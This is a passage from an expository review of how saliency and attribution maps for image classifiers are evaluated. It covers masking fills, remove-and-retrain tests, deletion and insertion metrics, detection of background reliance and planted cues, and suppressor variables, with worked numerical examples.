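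The fill colour itself can also suggest a class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out a prairie grouse, ResNet-50 often predicted "black grouse". Filling the gap with a generative model avoids odd colours but may bring the evidence back, because the model may well replace a dog's snout with another snout. No fill is neutral for every picture, so a masking study should repeat its measurements with several fills and report the results separately. An effect that appears with blur, noise, inpainting and layer masking is unlikely to be an artefact of any one of them.

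### Retraining and the shape of the hole

Another way to deal with unfamiliar pictures is to train new networks on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Khakzar and colleagues used to test their pathway gradient. The experimenter removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from both training and test pictures, then trains five new networks for each method and each amount of removal. If accuracy falls sharply, the method has ranked informative pixels highly.

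ROAR measures something different from Marcinek's experiment, however, because it tests a retrained network rather than the one that produced the maps. If we remove every dog and retrain, the new network may learn to recognise the class from lawns, even if the original never used them. Its accuracy would then measure how informative lawns are, not how much the original relied on them. Redundant evidence is also a problem, as in other removal tests, because if the dog and the lawn are each enough to identify the class, accuracy may not fall until both are removed.

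Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the hole. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate this effect with an equation from information theory:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask and x′ is the picture after the fill. I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another, and the vertical bar means "given that we know". The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. On the right, the first term is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape and position. The third is the information the mask would still add once we know the filled picture. If the hole is invisible, the third term largely cancels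 the second.

Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that must say whether an object is on the left or the right. Suppose each side is equally likely, and we use a perfect map to black out exactly the object. The remaining pixels contain no information about the side, so the first term is 0. The position of the hole gives the answer, so the second term is 1 bit. The black area shows exactly where the hole is, so the third term is 0. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for a retrained network to answer every picture correctly, so ROAR would give this perfect map the worst possible result.

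Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes removed pixels harder to detect by replacing each one with approximately the average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The test then runs on the original network without retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99 per cent. ROAD works best for scattered pixels, because filling in a region the size of a dog leaves a smooth patch whose outline a classifier might still recognise.

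*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD are also biased towards blurry maps. LICNN's maps could benefit from this bias because the method enlarges grids as coarse as 14 × 14 to the size of the picture. Comparing them with another method's maps at the same level of blur would remove the advantage.

Outlines matter even without retraining, because an ordinary classifier can already recognize many objects by shape. If an experimenter greys out a pair of sunglasses precisely, the grey silhouette may still lead the classifier to predict "sunglasses", and the experimenter may conclude that it had relied on the surrounding face. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured this effect by comparing intact object masks with broken ones, made by cutting each mask into four quarters and moving every quarter to the opposite corner. This keeps the masked area but destroys the shape.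 Layer masking gave lower average accuracy than grey or black fills with intact masks and higher average accuracy with broken ones, which suggests that it leaks less information through the outline.

Moving the quarters of the broken mask uncovers parts of the object, so the difference between intact and broken masks is informative only when compared across kinds of fill. One could test the outline alone by putting the filled silhouette on a plain picture or an unrelated photograph. If the intact silhouette raises the class score more than the broken one does, the outline contributes to the score, and the experiment needs a different fill.

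### Deletion, insertion and average drop

So far the experimenter has removed a region in one step. Deletion and insertion use the whole ranking of pixels. The definitions in Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), *Learn to Rank*, are

deletion = average over k of p(picture without its k highest-ranked pixels)

insertion = average over k of p(blank picture with only those k pixels restored)

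where p is the probability of the class and k runs from 1 to the number of pixels. A good ranking makes the probability fall early during deletion and rise early during insertion, so low deletion and high insertion are better.

Average drop uses the map's values instead of its ranking. The experimenter multiplies the picture by the map, which darkens areas with low values, and records the percentage by which the class probability falls. Any rise counts as 0. The score is the average over all pictures, and lower is better.

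For an example with three regions of equal size, suppose that a classifier gives "dog" these probabilities:

| Visible regions | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| Head, body and lawn | 0.90 |
| Head and body | 0.60 |
| Body and lawn | 0.50 |
| Head only | 0.40 |
| Lawn only | 0.30 |
| None | 0.05 |

A map that ranks the head first, the body second and the lawn third has a deletion value of (0.50 + 0.30 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.28 and an insertion value of (0.40 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.63. We now compare three maps with this ranking. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat a region as fully visible if its value is at least 0.8 and as hidden if its value is 0.1 or less.

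| Map | Head | Body | Lawn | Deletion | Insertion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 56% |
| Whole dog | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 33% |
| Everything | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0% |

Schinagl and colleagues point out that the deletion and insertion measures depend only on the order of the pixels, and they use this fact to train a network that directly produces maps that score well on both. Depending only on order is a serious limitation for testing isolation. A map that totals 5 on the dog and one that totals 7 can rank every pixel identically, so neither measure can distinguish the two maps or show whether the dog's total includes some of the lawn's contribution.

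Average drop does distinguish the three maps, but the one that marks everything gets the best score. A map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the picture unchanged, so its drop is always zero. If the classifier relies on the lawn, a map that correctly isolates the dog must cause a drop because it hides the lawn. A large drop can therefore mean either that the map is poor or that the background mattered.

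Two studies from 2026 show how much sharpness can affect these measures. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs. Ali, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *BarkNet-Lite*, trained one to identify 20 tree species from their bark. Both studies compare Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients separately at each position and here gave sharper maps. Each result is an average over 200 test pictures:

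| Task | Ranking | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs | Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.40% |
| Hand signs | Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.71% |
| Bark | Random | 0.342 | 0.354 | – |
| Bark | Grad-CAM++ | 0.306 | 0.454 | 35.21% |
| Bark | Grad-CAM | 0.298 | 0.476 | 6.64% |

The sharper maps did worse on every measure. For hand signs, Grad-CAM++ marked a compact area around the fingers, while Grad-CAM covered the whole hand and a little beyond. Keeping only the area Grad-CAM++ marked removed almost all of the network's confidence. Ahmed and Syfullah infer that the network's output depends on evidence from the whole hand, so the sharper maps leave out context that it uses.

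The gap of almost 44 points in average drop probably exaggerates the difference, because a narrower map darkens more of the picture and the network was not trained on such dark pictures. But Grad-CAM also scores better on deletion and insertion, which do not depend on how wide a map looks, so for hand signs the less sharp method also ranked the pixels better. For bark, the difference in deletion is slight (0.298 against 0.306), and the result is not fully independent confirmation because the research teams overlap.

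Neither study tested a suppression method, but they show that making a map more compact can make it less faithful, even when both versions peak on the right object. The random rankings are also useful because they show that a random order of pixels achieves an insertion value of 0.605, which would otherwise look respectable.

### A test for isolation

None of these measures compares the attribution values on the object with the object's contribution. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, come closer, because they change the background with masks that do not depend on their maps. They trained a mask generator together with a ResNet-18 classifier, using both masked and unmasked versions of each picture. In the masked versions, noise with the same average and spread as the picture's pixels replaces everything outside the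 mask. Masked pictures therefore resemble the classifier's training data.

For the test, they cut objects out with existing outlines and pasted them onto ten scenes, such as a beach and a forest. Their classifier was right 59.97 per cent of the time with its mask and 57.31 per cent without it, compared with 57.23 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18. The gain may be small because the masks keep about half of the picture on average and can let through much of the background. The generator also takes the whole picture as input, so the background can affect the mask itself.

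Formby and colleagues suggest comparing the classifier's predictions for each picture with and without masking. If the predictions differ, something outside the mask contributed to the unmasked prediction. If they match, the masked picture was sufficient for that prediction, but the classifier may still have used the rest of the picture. Testing isolation requires comparing class scores, which can change considerably even when the prediction stays the same.

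The following procedure would test LICNN or the feedback network on an ordinary classifier such as VGG-16:

1. Choose pictures with object masks that people drew independently, and fix the class and all settings before computing any maps.
2. For each picture, measure the original network's class score with object and background, with the object alone, with the background alone and with neither. Repeat this with several fills, including layer masking, and test the outlines separately.
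3. Compute the suppression map. Record the class score before gating, after gating and with every gate closed.
4. Put the same object, at the same size and position, on several other backgrounds. Recompute the gates, the scores and the map each time, leaving out the final normalisation.
5. Keep the background and replace the object with one from another class. Recompute the score and the map for the original class.

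Layer masking is especially useful in step 2 because, with an independent mask, the background's pixels cannot reach the output. Step 4 needs a control for pasting, since cut edges and mismatched light can change a score by themselves. Pasting the object onto a background of the same kind as the original, such as a different lawn, shows how large this effect is. Step 5 detects maps that pass for the wrong reason, since a method that only traced the object's edges or closed every gate could also give the same result on every background.

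In the two-by-two example, the dog score was 10 on the lawn, 6 on a blank background and 1 with neither. Assume that the network also scores 1 with every gate closed. The gated network might then give one of these results:

| Gated score on the lawn | Gated score on a blank background | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | The dog's contribution is complete and free of the lawn |
| 4 | 4 | The lawn has no effect, but the gates remove some of the dog's evidence |
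| 8 | 6 | Half of the lawn's effect remains |
| 10 | 6 | All of the lawn's effect remains |

The share that remains is the change in the gated score divided by the change in the original score. In the third row this is (8 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 50 per cent. The calculation makes sense only for pictures where the new background clearly changes the original score. If VGG-16 gives the dog the same score on every background, a stable gated score is not evidence that the gates removed anything.

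The map has to meet the same standard as the score. If it isolates the dog, the values inside the dog's outline should not change with the background, apart from small differences from pasting. If the map is meant to show amounts, those values should also add up to the dog's own contribution of 5. LICNN's maps add up activity or gradients instead of contributions to the score, so it is only fair to require that their values stay stable. Excitation Backprop distributes a fixed total of 1, so its maps can show at most whether the dog's share and its pattern change.

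It would count against the method if gated scores repeatedly rose and fell with the background, by more than pasting can explain and with every kind of fill. So would attribution values on the dog that change when only the lawn changes, even if every map stays within the dog's outline.

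## Can the maps expose a classifier that relies on the background?

An attribution map is most useful when a classifier gives the right answer for the wrong reason, for example by recognising cows from the pasture around them. To test whether a map would reveal this, we first need to measure how much the classifier relies on the background without using another map.

### Swapping and corrupting backgrounds

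In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured this reliance by pasting objects from ImageNet pictures onto backgrounds from other pictures. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and vehicle. In one version the background came from the object's own class, and in the other it came from a random class. Both versions contain pasting flaws, so the difference in accuracy between the two mainly shows the effect of the background's class.

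A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 82.3 per cent accurate with matching backgrounds and 76.3 per cent accurate with random ones. The gap grew from 6.0 to 14.3 points when the same architecture was trained only on the nine broad classes, and Xiao and colleagues could not establish why. Networks trained on backgrounds alone still named the missing object's class in roughly 40 to 50 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent by guessing.

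They found that for 87.5 per cent of the objects, at least one background made the network answer with the background's class, but this is a worst case chosen from many backgrounds. They also estimate that networks trained on the nine classes "require" the background for about 35 per cent of pictures, because the networks classified these pictures correctly in their original form but failed when the background was replaced with a random one. But a random background can also mislead a network, so the networks might have recognised some of these objects on a neutral background.

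Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, left the objects in place and added random noise to either the object or the background. They collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes and compared models by their relative foreground sensitivity:

(b − f) / (2 · min(m, 1 − m))

Here f is the accuracy with noise on the object, b is the accuracy with noise on the background, and m is the mean of the two. The denominator is the largest gap between f and b possible at that mean, so the result lies between −1 and 1. If f is 60 per cent and b is 80 per cent, the result is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. The accuracies that Cohen and Gilmore measured for their convolutional networks give +0.83 with inhibition and −0.13 without it.

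Noise on the object did more harm on average than noise on the background, but the models differed widely. ResNets trained to withstand adversarial attacks (small, deliberate changes to a picture) were much less sensitive to the object, relative to the background, than ordinary ResNets. The results also varied by class, and for ships, noise on the background often did more harm.

Moayeri and colleagues then computed Grad-CAM maps for the same models and measured their overlap with the object outlines. The average overlap was similar across models despite the large differences in sensitivity, so comparing overlap alone would not have shown which models relied more on the background. The maps still helped the researchers find suspicious pictures. When they sorted pictures by how little the map concentrated on the object, they found ships where the map highlighted the water and birds where it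 highlighted twigs.

### Background reliance in current models

Current models recognise objects mainly from the objects themselves, but the background still affects their accuracy. *How Far Is Too Far?* tested 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text. It replaced the objects in 1,137 ImageNet pictures with others, ranging from close relatives of the original to unrelated things. It ranked the classes by similarity using the weights that ten trained classifiers use to score them.

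Accuracy fell steadily as the object and the scene became less related, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the extremes. The decline occurred in all 35 models and remained after the researchers controlled for the object's size and position. For a minority of backgrounds, more often rooms and other human environments than nature scenes, accuracy rose instead.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 classes in 20 settings each, giving 33,000 pictures. A standard CLIP model's accuracy was 23.78 points lower on these pictures than on the originals. The drop varied by class, from almost nothing to more than 50 points. Part of it may come from the editing model, which can alter the object along with its surroundings.

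Agarwal and colleagues also estimate that the background causes only 9.1 per cent of CLIP's errors on ordinary ImageNet pictures. This is consistent with the 23.78 points, since the backgrounds in ordinary pictures usually fit the objects. But the estimate relies on their own attribution method, which assigns each error to the object or the background according to where the map falls. If the method attributes too little to the background, the estimate is too low.

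Training can reduce a classifier's reliance on the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a pre-training method for CLIP-type models that reaches over 90 per cent accuracy on the hardest group of Waterbirds pictures, even when every bird in the training set appears on its typical background. Large vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, may also rely on the background, even when the object in question is absent, according to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026).

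*How Far Is Too Far?* also describes cases where the vision transformer ViT-B/16 answered wrongly although many patches, read individually, gave the correct object. In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the object's class while the class token, which determines the answer, moved away from it. A map made from the patches would clearly mark the object in these pictures, even though the model's answer did not follow that evidence.

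### Regions that deserve no credit

Some tests of attribution methods build the correct answer into the network or the picture. Yang and Kim averaged the attribution on the object in their object classifier and subtracted the same average for their scene classifier. A good method should give a large difference. Grad-CAM did best among the methods that produce maps.

They also varied how much a scene classifier relied on a dog pasted into its training pictures. They trained one classifier with the dog in every picture of a bamboo forest, another with it in every picture of two kinds of scene, and so on up to all ten. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it cut the accuracy for that class from 97 to 78 per cent. When it appeared in all ten kinds of scene, accuracy fell only from 95 to 93 per cent, because the dog no longer indicated which scene it was. Grad-CAM's attribution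 to the dog fell along with this reliance, but Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's edges in every network.

Rao and colleagues put two different pictures of the same class in opposite corners of DiFull, their disconnected picture grid, and used each method to explain the output for one of them. Grad-CAM marked both, although the other picture could not have affected that output.

The cause is that Grad-CAM averages gradients across positions. Suppose a channel that responds to fur has the value 4 at one position in each of two pictures, and the gradient of the explained output is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to 0.5 and multiplies the whole channel by this average, so both positions get 2. Multiplying position by position would give 4 and 0. Methods that pass the ordinary gradient back do nearly perfectly on DiFull because the gradient for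 a disconnected picture is zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, a family in which Rao and colleagues include Excitation Backprop, also did well. But its results depend on how the network is implemented. Rao and colleagues show that one can construct a network with identical outputs for which the method assigns relevance to pixels that don't affect the output.

LICNN and the 2015 feedback network should both pass DiFull, judging by their rules. In a disconnected picture, every contribution weight is zero. LICNN's inhibition value is always positive, so it closes every location there. In the feedback network, each gate's gradient is zero, which is below the penalty λ, so the gates also close. But passing would be weak evidence of how the methods perform on ordinary pictures, whose backgrounds are connected to the output.

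Khakzar and colleagues constructed the picture instead, starting from random noise and optimising two patches against a trained network. The first patch raises the score for class A. The second raises the score for class B but leaves A's score unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. For class A, the second patch is therefore a null feature, one whose removal never changes the output, so a map for A should give it no credit. The table shows the share of its total credit that each method assigned to the null patch, averaged over 1,000 pictures. A lower share is better.

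| Method | Credit for the null patch |
|---|---|
| Extremal perturbations (the mask search by Fong and colleagues) | 0.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.84 |
| DeepSHAP (an approximation of Shapley values) | 1.03 |

The last value exceeds 1, so the measure can't be a simple share of a map with only positive values. Removing patches that should have had no effect still changed the output by about 7 per cent on average. The plain gradient may still correctly describe the effect of small changes to the patch, but it misrepresents the patch's contribution.

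This test, unlike DiFull, could be difficult for LICNN. The null patch is connected to the output, so its gradients can be nonzero and its locations can stay open. LICNN also sums maps from all layers, and early layers seem less reliable. When Khakzar and colleagues applied Grad-CAM++ to the first block of a ResNet instead of the last, the credit assigned to the null patch rose from 0.45 to 0.83.

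DiFull and the null-feature test measure whether a method gives credit to regions that had no effect on the output. Suppression methods are more likely to make the opposite mistake and leave out a background that did affect the output. A method could therefore do well on both tests and still hide the classifier's reliance on the background.

### Can people or programs find a planted cue?

Another way to test attribution maps is to plant a cue in the training pictures and see whether the maps reveal it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared in half of the pictures of each animal, and in the third, it appeared in none.

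Only the first group learned to use the watermark as a sign of a dog. Their AUROC, the probability that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, was 0.92 when the test pictures had the same pattern of watermarks. It fell to 0.79 when half the pictures of each animal had a watermark. The second group scored 0.89 on both sets.

The maps barely reflected this difference. With all five attribution methods, the watermark stood out in all three groups of networks. The presence of the watermark in a test picture explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the credit assigned to the watermark's area, while the training condition explained at most 3 per cent. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no classifier.

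Some of the credit given to the watermark may have been justified, however. Networks that never saw a watermark in training scored 0.90 on clean pictures and 0.87 when half the pictures had one, so the watermark probably disturbed their output a little. A map that marks the watermark could therefore be correct in showing that it affects the answer, but this wouldn't mean the network had learned it as a shortcut.

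Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a cue (a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background) to X-rays and dog pictures. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other pictures switched more than 85 per cent of the answers to the associated class. They compared the maps with an ideal map that marks only the cue, using a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical maps.

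For the tag in hand X-rays, gradient maps scored 0.65 on networks that relied on the tag and 0.56 on networks that did not. For dog breeds, the order was reversed, with 0.71 on networks with the reliance and 0.76 on those without it. All the attribution methods had trouble with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for. This is worrying for detecting background reliance in general, because a blur has no distinct shape for a map to outline.

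They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. For the classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without any explanation. With maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, the median was 3, whether or not people had been warned about possible cues. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The median was 2 only among participants who had been warned and used TCAV, a method that tests for named concepts.

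A map also cannot mark a cue that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with a network that learned to use a coloured patch to tell sheep from cows. The network misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow, and the Grad-CAM map for that picture couldn't show the patch. The researchers found the cue by tracing the prediction back to the training pictures. A classifier that relies on lawns to recognise dogs could similarly fail on a dog indoors because the lawn is missing, and no map of that picture would show a lawn.

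Programs may find more in the maps than people do. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 networks with a planted cue and 100 without it, then trained another classifier to tell from a single map which kind of network had produced it. On pictures of simple shapes, this classifier was right 80 per cent of the time when the cue was a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise over the whole picture, against 50 per cent for guessing. The maps therefore contain information about the cue that people often cannot see. But the classifier learned from maps of 140 networks known to have been trained with or without the cue, and it was tested on the same cue. An auditor looking for an unknown cue in one network has no such examples.

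Other checks combine maps from many pictures. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) ranks parts of the picture, such as a watermark, by their average attribution in a classifier for horses and zebras. When 25 per cent of the relevant training pictures had watermarks, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, near the top, although it changed accuracy by only 3.6 points. When more of the pictures had watermarks, the effect on accuracy grew to 50 points, but the average rank only improved to 1.5. The ranking revealed the classifier's reliance on the watermark while the effect on accuracy was still small, but it was a poor measure of how strong that reliance was.

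Researchers can also group similar maps and look for unusual clusters. This is how they discovered that a horse classifier was using photographers' watermarks. According to *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), a person still has to decide whether each cluster reflects a legitimate feature or a spurious one. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) replaces part of this judgement with a statistical test that divides pictures into blocks and compares the blocks' importance rankings across several models.

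These checks could find a background cue only if the maps contained values for the background. If a suppression method sets those values to zero, no later analysis can recover them. At best, a program could look for indirect traces in the values that remain on the object.

### The test that suppression methods need

The decisive test for a suppression method is a classifier that is known to use the background. Suppose that a picture shows a dog in a bamboo forest. The correct map depends on the classifier and on what the map is supposed to show:

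| The classifier uses | Map of reliance | Map of the dog's own contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dog | Dog marked, forest blank | Dog marked, forest blank |
| Only the forest | Forest marked, dog blank | Almost blank everywhere |
| Both | Both marked | Only the dog marked |

For the second classifier, a map that shows only the dog is wrong on either reading. The dog contributes almost nothing to this classifier's output, so even a method that isolates the dog's contribution should produce a nearly blank map.

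No published study appears to have run this test on LICNN or the feedback network, although this is less certain for the feedback network. Yang and Kim, Rao and colleagues, and Khakzar and colleagues evaluated neither method. The closest work is Marcinek's, but he studied an ordinary VGG-16, not a classifier known to rely on the background. His picture of the golden retriever and the taxi is a single example of the failure this test is meant to detect.

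The result is hard to predict for LICNN. If the class is "bamboo forest", the strongest gradients may well fall on the bamboo, and the method could correctly suppress activity on the dog. It is more likely to fail when a classifier uses both the dog and the forest, with strong evidence concentrated on the dog and weak evidence spread across the forest. There is some indirect evidence for the 2018 feedback network. Its "recovering" procedure can match Guided Backpropagation, which kept highlighting the dog in Yang and Kim's images however little the classifier relied on it.

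Yang and Kim's ten scene classifiers would suit this experiment, because the dog's importance varies between them while the picture stays the same. The attribution on the dog should fall as the classifier relies on it less. The experiment would have to omit both LICNN's final normalisation and Yang and Kim's rescaling of each map to the range 0 to 1, because either step could make a nearly blank map bright. A nearly blank map might be the correct answer for the second classifier in the table.

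Clark and colleagues' watermark networks would test whether the maps can expose a smaller cue, ideally with the watermark placed well away from the animal. If a suppression map leaves the watermark blank in all three groups, it misses a shortcut that changed the first group's AUROC by 0.13. If it marks the watermark equally in all three, it is probably responding to visible edges. The map would reveal the shortcut only if it marked the watermark clearly more strongly in the networks that learned to use it.

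Marcinek suggests that saliency maps could help train classifiers that rely less on the background. The maps should first be tested to see whether they expose this reliance. If a map omits part of the background that a classifier relies on, training guided by the map could leave that reliance in place.

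## What can a map on the object say about the reasons for a classification?

If an attribution map lies on the object and agrees with every masking test, it correctly shows which pixels mattered. But a pixel on a dog has a colour and is also part of an outline and a texture, and the map gives one number for all three. The blank area around the dog is also hard to interpret, because a classifier can depend on background pixels that contain no information about the class.

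### Position and property

A photograph in *Natural Adversarial Examples* by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) shows a dragonfly and a shovel. According to Marcinek, the picture is misclassified as "banana" when the shovel is yellow, but correctly classified as "dragonfly" when it is another colour.

Recolouring the shovel reveals that its colour led to the answer "banana", which an attribution map could not show. A map for "banana" might have marked the shovel, and covering the shovel might have restored the answer "dragonfly", but both results would also fit a classifier that mistook the shovel's shape for a banana. A suppression map that showed only the dragonfly would have left out the shovel. However, this is a single photograph, and repainting an object can change its brightness as well as its hue. Testing shovels in several colours of equal brightness would separate the effect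 of hue from that of brightness.

A misleading cue can also lie on the object itself. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a dragonfly that a network classified as a skunk, which they attribute to its black and white colours. They also show a candle classified as a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94 per cent confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face. A map for "skunk" that covers the dragonfly could look the same as a map for "dragonfly" from a network that recognises the wings. Hendrycks and colleagues inferred these causes by looking through tens of thousands of pictures, which is weaker evidence than recolouring the shovel.

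Besides their watermark study, Clark and colleagues ran an experiment with a cue of this kind. They darkened half of 15,000 animal pictures and lightened half of 15,000 vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures reached an AUROC of 0.97 on test pictures with the same pattern. When dark and light pictures were equally common in both classes, the AUROC fell to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The cue affects every pixel, so a map confined to the animal would include pixels that carry the cue but would not show that the network used it.

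Splitting the maps by property did not solve the problem. Clark and colleagues encoded each picture as hue, lightness and saturation and measured the share of the total attribution that went to lightness. With four of the five methods, this share rose and fell with the brightness of the test picture, but it was much the same whether or not the network had learned to use brightness as a cue.

Attribution values can depend on how the picture is encoded. Clark and colleagues repeated the watermark experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The networks performed about as well as before, but with two of the methods, adding the watermark now lowered the attribution to its area instead of raising it.

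A linear classifier with one pixel shows how this can happen. If the pixel has the value 0.9 and the weight 2, it contributes 1.8 to the score. On the reversed scale its value is 0.1, and an equivalent classifier computes 2 − 2 × 0.1, which is also 1.8. But the weight is now −2, so value times weight is −0.2. The picture and the score are unchanged, but value times weight compares the pixel with zero, which meant black on the original scale and means white on the reversed one.

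### Background pixels that cancel noise

A background pixel that contains no information about the class by itself can still improve a classifier's prediction in combination with another input. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, a term unrelated to suppression methods. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the target as possible examples in photographs.

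The simplest case, which Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, needs only two pixels:

object pixel = z + n

background pixel = n

score = (z + n) − n = z

Here z is the signal that determines the class, and n is noise that affects both pixels equally. Suppose a classifier has to tell pale dogs (z = 1) from dark dogs (z = −1). The dogs stand in front of a wall, in bright light (n = 1) or dim light (n = −1), and all four combinations are equally common. A positive score means "pale".

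| Picture | Dog pixel | Wall pixel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale dog, bright light | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pale dog, dim light | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Dark dog, bright light | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dark dog, dim light | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The classifier is always right. It would do no better than chance with the wall pixel alone, because a bright wall is as common behind a dark dog as behind a pale one. It would be right 75 per cent of the time with the dog pixel alone, because a value of 0 fits both a pale dog in dim light and a dark dog in bright light.

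In the second picture, the wall pixel contributes the whole score of 1 for "pale" and the dog pixel contributes 0, so a map that correctly shows the dog's contribution would be blank.

In practice, the noise in two pixels may be only partly shared. Wilming and colleagues derive the best weights for that case too:

background weight / object weight = −c · s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the noise in the two pixels, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the object pixel and the background pixel. With c = 0.8, s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 0.5, the ratio is −3.2. The background pixel then has more than three times the weight of the object pixel, although it still contains no class information by itself.

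### Influence and evidence

Setting the wall pixel to its average value of 0 reduces the classifier's accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, so the classifier relies on the wall. But the wall looks the same on average for both classes, so it is not evidence for "pale" in the way that a lawn can be evidence for "dog". It is informative only together with the dog pixel. If the dog pixel is 0, a dim wall means the dog is pale.

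Haufe and colleagues point out that the phrase "using a feature" is ambiguous. If someone turns up the lamp, both pixels rise by the same amount and the score doesn't change. If someone edits only the wall pixel, the score changes by one point for every unit. Masking experiments make the second kind of change, so they detect that the model relies on the background, but they don't show whether the background suggests a class or corrects for the light. The same ambiguity arises outside image classification. A hiring model with a weight on sex may be exploiting information about sex or removing the effect of sex from another input.

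Several standard methods assign importance to the suppressor. The gradient marks the wall as strongly as the dog because the two weights are equal in size. Wilming and colleagues show that pixel flipping, which removes inputs and measures how much the predictions worsen, also gives the suppressor some importance whenever the noise is correlated. A faithfulness test would therefore score a map higher for marking the wall. That is correct if the map is meant to show what the classifier relies on, but misleading to anyone who concludes that pale dogs tend to stand in front of a certain kind of wall.

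An approach called Pattern asks instead how each pixel varies with the score across many pictures. It calculates their covariance, which in this example is the average of pixel value times score, because all the averages are zero:

dog: (2 · 1 + 0 · 1 + 0 · (−1) + (−2) · (−1)) / 4 = 1

wall: (1 · 1 + (−1) · 1 + 1 · (−1) + (−1) · (−1)) / 4 = 0

The resulting map marks the dog and leaves the wall blank, much as a suppression map might. Here, though, the blank means that the wall's brightness does not vary with the score. If pale dogs usually stood on lawns, Pattern would mark the lawn. LICNN cannot distinguish these two cases, because it compares gradients within one picture and does not measure how the pixels vary across others.

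Someone who had seen only maps confined to the dog would also have no reason to expect one kind of error. Suppose a pale dog lies in the shade in front of a sunlit wall. The dog pixel is 1 − 1 = 0, the wall pixel is 1 and the score is −1, so the classifier wrongly outputs "dark".

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends Pattern to neural networks. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation to the classifier around one picture, then measures how each pixel varies with the approximation's output across similar training pictures.

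PatternLocal was tested on artificial images of block shapes on a noisy background, where smoothing the noise creates suppressor pixels around the shapes. The images come from *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), which found that popular attribution methods often do no better than random maps or edge detectors. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods on the non-linear tasks, but simple edge filters did as well or better when the shapes could move and rotate in smoothed noise. PatternLocal also assumes that images are roughly aligned with one another, which is more realistic for medical scans than for ordinary photographs.

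Nobody seems to know how much suppressors matter in photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes their practical effect as hard to estimate and likely to differ between applications. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that suppressors are the main source of background attribution. Learning to cancel watermarks would have helped the networks trained on images with watermarks unrelated to the class, but not those trained without watermarks. Yet the maps showed more attribution to the watermark in the second group. The two-pixel example proves that a classifier can rely on background that carries no class information, but not that VGG-16 does so to any great extent.

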